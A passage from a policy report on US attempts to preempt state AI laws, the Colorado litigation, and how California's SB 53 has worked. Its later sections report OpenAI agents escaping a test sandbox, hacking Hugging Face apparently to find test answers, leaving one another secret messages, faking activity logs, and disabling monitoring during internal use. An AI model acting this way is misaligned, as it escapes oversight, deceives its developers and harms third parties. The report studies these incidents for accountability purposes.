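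By December 2, Rogers was saying the proposal had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. Scalise told reporters the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, but that Republicans were still looking for another. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri welcomed the news and called the clause "a terrible provision", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Negotiators left the clause out of the compromise defense bill they released the following Sunday, MeriTalk reports. Trump then turned to an executive order, which he signed on December 11.

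### Why supporters chose the defense bill

Congress passes a defense bill every year, and few members want to vote against it. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of this bill. Supporters of preemption "always look to attach it to something that they know will pass", said Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat (quoted in Jones, *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*).

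Putting the AI clause in the defense bill would also have made it harder to remove. The moratorium was defeated in July because any senator could demand a vote on removing it. Once negotiators agree on a final defense bill, however, members normally vote on the whole text, so a senator would have had to vote against the military budget to oppose the AI clause.

But the defense bill, unlike the July budget bill, was open to a filibuster.

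| | Budget bill, July 2025 | Defense bill, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate votes needed | Simple majority | 60, if opponents filibuster |
| Republican seats | 53 | 53 |
| Democratic votes needed if every Republican agrees | None | 7 |
| Democratic votes needed if three Republicans refuse | None, if the Vice President breaks the tie | 10 |
| Main limit on unrelated material | Byrd rule | Agreement of the committee leaders responsible for the subject |
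| Vote on the AI clause alone | Yes, 99 to 1 to remove it | None |
| What stopped it | Blackburn left the compromise, and Republicans gave up | Leaders dropped it before publishing the bill |

In a letter on November 20, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their fellow Democrats to oppose the whole defense bill if it contained an AI moratorium. They wrote that Democrats had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law. This was true if at least 41 senators were willing to hold up the bill. Many Democrats usually vote for the defense bill, so it was not certain that they would unite against it, which is probably why Markey and Warren wrote the letter.

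Everett (2025) reported on December 1, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute stop the defense bill from passing. An unpopular addition to a must-pass bill can therefore fail because the bill's managers have good reason to remove anything that might delay it.

The two attempts failed for different reasons. In July, nearly all the moratorium's supporters abandoned it after Blackburn left the compromise. In December, supporters of preemption could not satisfy the committee leaders and probably did not have 60 votes. No record shows which objection was decisive, so it is hard to say how much the outside groups contributed. Rogers had cited the committees' disagreement as his reason within days of Scalise's announcement.

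### The White House framework

The next proposals were separate bills. Cruz had already introduced one in September 2025, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. It would not displace state laws, but he presented it as part of a broader plan that included limits on them.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for a national AI law. It asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. Accounts by Lennett and AP give the proposed division of power:

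| States could not | States could still |
|---|---|
| Regulate the development of AI | Enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud |
| Penalize developers when someone else uses their product unlawfully | Decide where companies may build data centers |
| Unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it | Set rules for their own use of AI, for example in policing or schools |

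The first prohibition would probably displace most provisions of the three frontier laws, since they tell developers how to document and manage the risks of their models. It is less clear whether it would displace the rules on reporting incidents, because those also apply after a model is released. But the framework would also stop states from governing "areas better suited to the Federal Government", and the administration could argue that catastrophic risk is such an area. The prohibition on penalties for other people's conduct would matter less for these laws, because they fine developers for their own failures to publish, report or keep a promise.

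Congress would not have to replace the blocked state laws with similar federal duties. The framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and relied on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told AP that the framework did too little about the risks. Some AI safety advocates hoped that Marsha Blackburn and other influential Republicans would insist on stronger protection against catastrophic risks.

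The framework could also displace laws in Republican states. A Texas law requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose certain uses of AI, and bans the development of AI that encourages suicide. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told AP that a federal law based on the framework could "knock out parts" of the Texas law and leave others. Earlier that month, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump objecting to his administration's interference in state AI legislation.

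House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, saw it as an attempt to build "a larger tent" because it also covered children, electricity prices and copies of people's voices. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the framework did not hold AI companies accountable.

### The trade for child-safety rules

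Before the defense bill attempt ended, Republicans were already considering joining preemption with rules to protect children online, according to a Politico report cited by Tech Brew (2025). By March 2026, House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS.

Blackburn was the obvious partner. In 2025 she had said that Congress could not block state laws until it passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). On March 18, 2026, she released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which paired preemption with KOSA.

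The draft covers far more than children's safety. Chatbot developers would have a duty of care requiring them to take steps to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to users. Chatbots would have to check users' ages, and minors could not use AI companions. The draft also includes the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal property right in their voice and likeness. Other parts would require audits of high-risk AI for political bias and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

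These provisions answer the objections of several groups that helped defeat the moratorium. Parents would get KOSA, performers would get protection against digital copies of themselves, and AI safety groups would get a Department of Energy program to test advanced systems for severe risks. The program could be valuable, but it would not replace the published frameworks, incident reports or whistleblower rights in the state laws. If parents and performers accepted such a bargain, the safety groups would lose some of their most persuasive allies.

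The attempt to win votes for AI preemption by offering children's online safety legislation in return has so far failed, partly because Republicans disagree about that legislation. The Senate passed KOSA as part of a package in July 2024, but it did not pass the House, where Republican leaders opposed it. In February 2026 a House committee advanced its own children's package, largely on party lines. The package dropped KOSA's duty of care and preempted more state law. Blackburn and Senate Democrats objected, in part to the broader preemption.

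Blackburn kept negotiating with the White House. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported in June that she wanted the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in return for preempting some state AI laws. Her spokesperson said the package would not be "blanket pre-emption". Axios doubted that Congress could finish the package, with the August recess approaching in an election year. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that none of the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

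Another group of Senate negotiators was by then considering much stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. The draft would also override state AI laws in exchange for this blocking power, which none of the three frontier laws contains.

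### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

No preemption text had surfaced in the fiscal 2027 defense bill by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on June 4. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes several AI provisions, including a system for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's own AI, but none on state laws. The House passed the bill 219 to 206 on July 22, and MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not mention preemption either.

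The bill has still attracted other proposals about AI. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported on one in September. By the end of November, the main dispute was over exports of advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also named chip exports as the AI issue on which Congress might act before January.

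Congress could still add preemption until it settles the final text. In 2025, Scalise began his attempt after both chambers had passed versions without it. On July 14, 2026, a Senate vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed by 50 to 46 after Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost. An AI preemption clause would give Democrats another reason to oppose the bill.

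### How much support preemption has in Congress

The failures are good evidence that Congress would not block state AI laws while offering little in return, even with Republicans controlling both chambers and the President in favor. They are weaker evidence that most members oppose preemption in principle, because the Senate's only recorded vote on it came after the July compromise had collapsed, and congressional leaders dropped the defense bill clause before it came to a vote.

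Some Democrats objected mainly to how preemption was being pursued. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona told Jones that AI preemption had no connection to the defense bill and that Congress had better ways to write AI rules, though he also wanted states to keep some say. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and a member of the House leadership, complained that the White House and technology companies were talking only to Republican leaders, and he invited both to work with other members on a solution. Several senior Democrats told Jones that if they won the House, they would make a national AI standard a priority in their first year. Democrats have since won the House.

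The new Senate will make preemption without federal rules much harder to pass. With 44 seats, Republicans would need 16 Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, up from seven in 2025, and Democratic leaders would decide which bills reach the floor. The industry's language has changed too. At the December 1 panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". He asked for a consistent national standard, which could be strict or lenient.

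## What the President can do without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after the defense bill attempt failed. It directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, make some federal grants depend on those laws, and look for existing federal powers that might override them. The order itself does not cancel any state law. Over the next year, Colorado rewrote an AI law that the Justice Department was attacking in court, and a frontier AI bill in Utah died after the White House objected to it. No judge ruled in either case on what a state may do.

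### The order, clause by clause

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with three complaints. Fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. Some state laws require companies to build ideological bias into their models. And some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination is the only one it singles out. The order then gives out these tasks:

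| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Nothing published by June 22 |
| 5 | Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | No notice by June 22 |
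| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state laws | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list on June 22 |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposal issued on July 1 |
| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend a national AI law to Congress | None | Framework published on March 20 |

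**The task force** may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". That judgment has no effect on a state until a court agrees. As the Washington Legal Foundation notes, a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the plaintiff must prove it unconstitutional.

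**The Commerce Department's list** would not bind a state either, but the grant condition and the FCC's deadline both depend on it. At a minimum, it must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The second category could include the frontier laws, which mostly require companies to disclose information.

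**The broadband condition** applies to the part of the BEAD program's money that states do not need for building networks. The Commerce Department runs the program, and the theory is that it can therefore decide which states qualify for that money. The main objection is that the spending power belongs to Congress, which did not write this condition. Five months before the order, the Senate rejected an attempt to tie broadband money to state AI laws.

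The order tells the department to explain how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects, which suggests its drafters had in mind the rule in *South Dakota v. Dole* that a condition must relate to the grant's purpose. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep it and still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

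A state becomes ineligible for the broadband money only when its law is on the list, so no state could have lost any under this condition by June 22. Broadband Breakfast mentions neither a published list nor a state that had lost funding in its November 29 review of the federal campaign. This suggests that no state had lost funding by then, but it does not rule out a less noticed decision in the second half of the year.

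**The FCC's task** is potentially the most important for the frontier laws, because a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" would cover the same subjects. The theory is that a valid federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can. But the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and Congress has never told it to regulate AI developers. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, holding that the commission cannot preempt the states where it has no power to regulate.

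**The FTC's task** rests on a more inventive argument, which starts from the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Under this argument, a developer would deceive its users if it obeyed a state law that made it change a model's accurate answers. Because the developer could not comply with both laws, the federal one would prevail.

On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already replaced that act by the time of the vote. EPIC, the privacy group, replied on July 31 that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot do so by itself, since it is only the agency's reading of the law. A court could still adopt that reading, but it would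 first have to find that a state had required a company to mislead people.

The theory would be hard to extend to the frontier laws because they do not tell developers what a model may say. They also forbid developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with a federal ban on deception.

**The exemptions** in Section 8 cover state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI, but they apply only to the recommendation that White House advisers were to write for Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. State legislators who consider such laws safe are assuming that the administration will decide, for political reasons, not to challenge them.

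### What happened in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and medical treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with "reservations", and within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the senator who introduced it said they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called the law "really problematic". Legislators met in a special session that month but agreed only to postpone the law until June 30, 2026.

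This history comes from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. xAI made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. It objected particularly to the law's definition of discrimination, which exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI said the law would force it to change its model, Grok, to reflect Colorado's views, and that each violation could cost it $20,000.

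The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. In its announcement, the department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some deliberate ones (Justice Department, 2026). Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. Colorado did not object, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important.

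Accounts differ on who then stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. The Washington Legal Foundation credits the task force with its first victory and reports that the court "fully blocked enforcement". Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, describes the halt as a voluntary freeze that the chief judge approved within hours.

The docket, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, supports part of each account. On April 24 the parties, including Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case and temporarily halt enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, not the chief judge, granted the request on April 27. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) made the halt binding and barred Weiser from bringing cases or opening investigations. Chung gave practical reasons, such as sparing both sides the cost of litigation, and did not rule on whether the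 law was constitutional.

The order began as a temporary truce but lasts longer than that suggests. It protects any conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law, and the docket showed no such request by November 16. The order also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session, so by agreeing to pause a law he disliked, Weiser also gave up the power to enforce its successor for now.

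Polis signed that successor, the narrower disclosure law, on May 14. EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature. When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the law that session, which had only about five weeks left. But the governor and attorney general had wanted a narrower law for nearly two years, and legislators already faced a deadline because the law was due to take effect on June 30. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the parties cited a possible replacement as a reason for the pause. Federal pressure probably affected the timing of Colorado's action more than its aims.

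It is also unclear how much of this was the task force's work. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states. The law firm still thinks the intervention could well have resulted from Trump's order.

### Could a court strike down a frontier law?

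Bloomberg Government described the Colorado intervention as the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation, so the administration had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court by late April. SB 315 did not become law until the summer. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce any court ruling. None of the lawsuits in these accounts targets a frontier law, but the accounts are too few to rule out a later private lawsuit.

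The Justice Department's equal protection argument would help little in such a case, because the frontier laws do not distinguish between groups of people. Without an equal protection claim, the department would also lose the automatic right to join that it used in xAI's case. It would have to bring its own suit or ask the court's permission to join. A challenger could make three other arguments.

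**Interstate commerce.** Under the dormant commerce clause, which judges have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. xAI argued first that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI could be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok to help treat a visitor from Colorado. In the California pork case, the Supreme Court allowed a state law to affect other states, but it distinguished such effects from directly regulating transactions that have no connection to the state.

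California is well placed to answer this argument. As xAI noted in its complaint, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there, so SB 53 mostly governs what companies do in their home state. New York and Illinois have a good case for regulating models offered to their residents, but a weaker case for requiring a California company to summarize the risks from models it uses only internally.

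xAI's second argument asks a court to weigh burdens against benefits. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI said that it might have to retrain Grok to satisfy Colorado, and that the legislature had made no findings that AI was causing discrimination. A frontier law does not make anyone retrain a model. Its burden is documentation, reporting and, in Illinois, an audit.

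A challenger would call the benefits speculative, since no AI catastrophe of the kind these laws describe has happened. It could add that New Yorkers gain little from safety frameworks that California already makes companies publish. But the states would probably win. The possible harm includes more than fifty deaths, and to strike down the laws, a court would have to find the cost of paperwork clearly excessive compared with even a small reduction in that risk.

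**Free speech.** NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argues that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgments that the First Amendment protects. This argument is most useful against laws that regulate model outputs. Frontier laws are more vulnerable to the rule against compelled speech, because requiring a company to publish a safety framework compels it to speak.

Courts usually examine compelled speech strictly, but since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) they have applied a more lenient test to some disclosures in commercial speech, such as calorie counts on menus, if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial. xAI argued that Colorado's disclosures did not qualify for this test because they were not advertising, required subjective judgments about bias, and forced the company to take a side in a political debate.

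A frontier developer could make much the same argument about its safety framework, because it cannot explain when a model becomes dangerous without making predictions, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. This is the most serious of the three arguments. The state's best reply is that the developer chooses its own thresholds and may say it thinks the risk is small. Colorado also wrote a disputed idea of discrimination into its disclosures, whereas hardly anyone disputes that a weapon that kills fifty people is a catastrophe.

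To survive strict review, a state must also show that it had no less restrictive way to reach its goal. xAI suggested that Colorado could test models itself and publish the results. That would work poorly for frontier safety, because a state cannot test a company's unreleased models or check from outside how well it guards their weights. Incident reports are easier to defend than frameworks, because they describe events and go to a government office rather than to the public.

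The closest ruling comes from xAI's earlier lawsuit over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. The decision is encouraging for California, but it was preliminary, and a description of training data is more factual than a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

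Winning this argument could also hurt the administration. The First Amendment binds the federal government too, so a ruling that California may not require safety disclosures would endanger the FCC standard that Trump's order contemplates and the disclosure duties in the FRONTIER Act. Some of the order's supporters also do not want to attack transparency. The America First Policy Institute, which praises Trump's leadership on AI, lists transparency and child safety among the "protections" that a federal framework should distinguish from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

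**Conflict with federal policy.** The last argument is that state laws obstruct the national policy of keeping AI regulation light. Its weakness is that the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and a President's policy is not in itself federal law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote four days after the order that the President "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's court rules, even to carry out a treaty obligation.

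Presidents have more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court set aside a California insurance law that interfered with the President's agreements with foreign governments. The administration could cite the AI race with China, but it would need to show that publishing a safety framework obstructs something comparable to those agreements. The June 2026 order on classified testing doesn't help much, because the testing is voluntary and a developer can take part while obeying every state law.

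### Pressure on state legislators

The White House can also ask states not to legislate. On February 12, 2026, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, about HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The office wrote that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to The Next Web, as cited by Broadband Breakfast. The letter made no legal claim and left little room to negotiate amendments.

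The White House promised in December not to ask Congress to preempt child safety laws. Two months later it opposed a bill that included a child protection plan for large chatbots.

The bill then died in the Senate, whose majority leader had received the letter. The timing makes the letter a likely cause, but state bills often fail for other reasons, and no senator's account shows that it changed votes. Fiefia has since won a seat in the Senate, so the letter may only have delayed the bill.

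Threats to withhold funding can also influence states before anyone carries them out. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says that the broadband threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for listing onerous laws. Legislators deciding in February whether to risk federal money could not know that the list would be late. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because legislators who don't push a bill leave little evidence of why.

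Colorado is the only one of these states that changed an existing law. Its legislature passed a revision that state leaders already wanted, and a lawsuit added pressure. In Utah and Virginia, federal pressure seems to have discouraged new laws. The Utah letter is the clearest case involving a frontier bill, and it took the administration almost no effort.

A letter like this depends on its recipient's willingness to please the President. MultiState lists Florida as well as Utah among the states where the administration pressed its Republican allies. The administration had no such influence over the Democratic leaders of the states with frontier laws, and New York and Illinois both enacted theirs after Trump signed his order. The administration can remove those laws only if a court accepts one of its legal theories or Congress passes a statute.

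## Whether the state laws have made AI development safer

Neither Congress nor the President has overridden the state frontier laws, but only California's SB 53, in force for almost a year, has a record to examine. Supporters expect such a law to get safety plans published, bring dangerous incidents to light and make developers more careful. There is good evidence that SB 53 has led developers to publish documents, but poor evidence that it reveals incidents, because the state did not require a report of the best-known incident of 2026. There is very little evidence on whether developers now act more carefully.

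### The published frameworks

Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Both companies kept their older voluntary safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

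Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework required by law makes it clearer what a company has legally promised. The company can change the voluntary policy whenever it likes, but it must publish and justify any material change to the framework. The separation also gives the company a reason to keep its most demanding commitments in the voluntary policy, where breaking them would not breach the framework. It could still be fined for misleading the public about those commitments.

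xAI's short framework shows how little a company can write. Bullock, who calls it "barebones", still thinks it complies with SB 53. He also doubts that New York's financial regulator could use its rulemaking power to oversee California software companies as rigorously as a federal agency could.

OpenAI wrote its newer framework around its legal duties, so readers can more easily check whether it covers each required subject. But the company's safeguards aren't necessarily any better than they were under the Preparedness Framework alone.

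SB 53 also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments few and vague, because that makes them less likely to violate one. Bullock says xAI's competitors typically disclose more than xAI does, so something else, perhaps pressure from customers or European regulators, must be leading them to write more than the minimum.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert research review published in February, found few outside assessments of whether companies follow these documents, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standard audit existed. It called the effectiveness of safety frameworks "uncertain" and noted that they rarely set the kind of numerical limits on risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The review appeared a month after SB 53 took effect, so it describes the situation before the law rather than the law's results.

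To test whether SB 53 improved each company's safety policies, researchers could score the versions from before and after January 2026 against the ten subjects the law requires them to cover, without knowing which version they were reading. Researchers would still find it hard to separate the law's effect from that of European Union rules, which apply to many of the same companies.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

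The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

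OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. There OpenAI said that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

This dispute shows both how SB 53 can work and where it is weak. An outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done, and under SB 53 the company could be fined for a mismatch. But OpenAI wrote the promise and then explained what it meant in a document released alongside the model. If a developer can resolve ambiguities in its own favor when it releases a model, its framework restrains it much less than the wording suggests. OpenAI could have rewritten the passage, but it would have had to publish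 a justification if the change was material.

The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's fines. The dispute was unresolved when Fortune reported it. The attorney general can look into such a complaint without announcing it, so his silence wouldn't mean he had rejected it.

### Incidents that developers did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

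SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. He told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. Shortly before passing the bill, legislators had narrowed the reporting duty with an amendment that limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

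The state's conclusion is open to question, because developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody is hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

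That looks much like deceiving the developer. The state would also have to judge that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR published its report after Snow spoke. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Several other incidents became public after July. The dates in the table come from Mission Local, press accounts of the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and a complaint by four nonprofits. The last column is based on the law's wording where no official view is available.

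| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Was a report due under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 16, from Hugging Face | No, according to the state |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | May 2026 | September, from Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI models obtain non-public data from Australian government sites | June 2026 | September 23, from press reports | Probably not, unless somebody was hurt |
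| OpenAI agents in internal use suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Not stated | Early October, from OpenAI | Possibly, as deception of the developer |

The last case seems closest to an incident that SB 53 requires companies to report. The agents were in use inside the company, so the exclusion for tests may not apply, and disabling a monitor is close to what the law's deception category describes. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

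The public waited about four months to hear of the German incident and three to hear of the Australian one. Under a broader reporting duty, state officials would have heard sooner, but only about incidents the developer had noticed. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control in July until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. So if the law had required developers to report all escapes from a test environment, even harmless ones, OpenAI might have alerted the state before the attack.

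New York and Illinois will not close this gap in January, because they define a critical safety incident the same way. A similar attack in 2027 would probably go unreported there too.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would directly address the July incident, because one of the models involved was unreleased. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

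### What California has disclosed

California does not appear to have published the number of incident reports it has received. SB 53 does not require it to until January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin producing yearly reports with anonymized totals. The incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but officials may redact even the copies legislators see (CalMatters, 2025).

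Legislators seem to know little more than the public. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, told the committee it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark is too sweeping if it includes the duty to publish frameworks, since at least some companies had done so by then. But it fairly describes the confidential duties, which nobody outside the state government and the companies can check.

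The largest of these duties is to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used internally. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, describes this duty on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If five to eight companies each sent one summary every quarter, the office should have received 15 to 24 by the end of September. Publishing the number received would reveal no trade secrets and show whether companies are meeting the most basic part of the duty.

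No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public either. Attorney General Rob Bonta has been active on AI, but mostly under other laws. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program. At the time he was also investigating xAI over sexual images made without people's consent, an issue unrelated to catastrophic risk (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)).

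Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Alabama's attorney general had announced his own subpoena on August 21 (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Alabama has no frontier law, so a state evidently does not need one to demand answers after an incident becomes public.

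### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored signs that agents had escaped. The suit makes two claims, under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 could still matter because the competition law covers unlawful business practices, which would include violating SB 53.

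The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. But Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could affect the company far more than a fine. SB 53 would support a case about a broken promise or a missing report, while the nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing itself was too dangerous.

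OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The figure comes from the company's own reports. It is not a count of confirmed attacks, and some of the cases may have been minor. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

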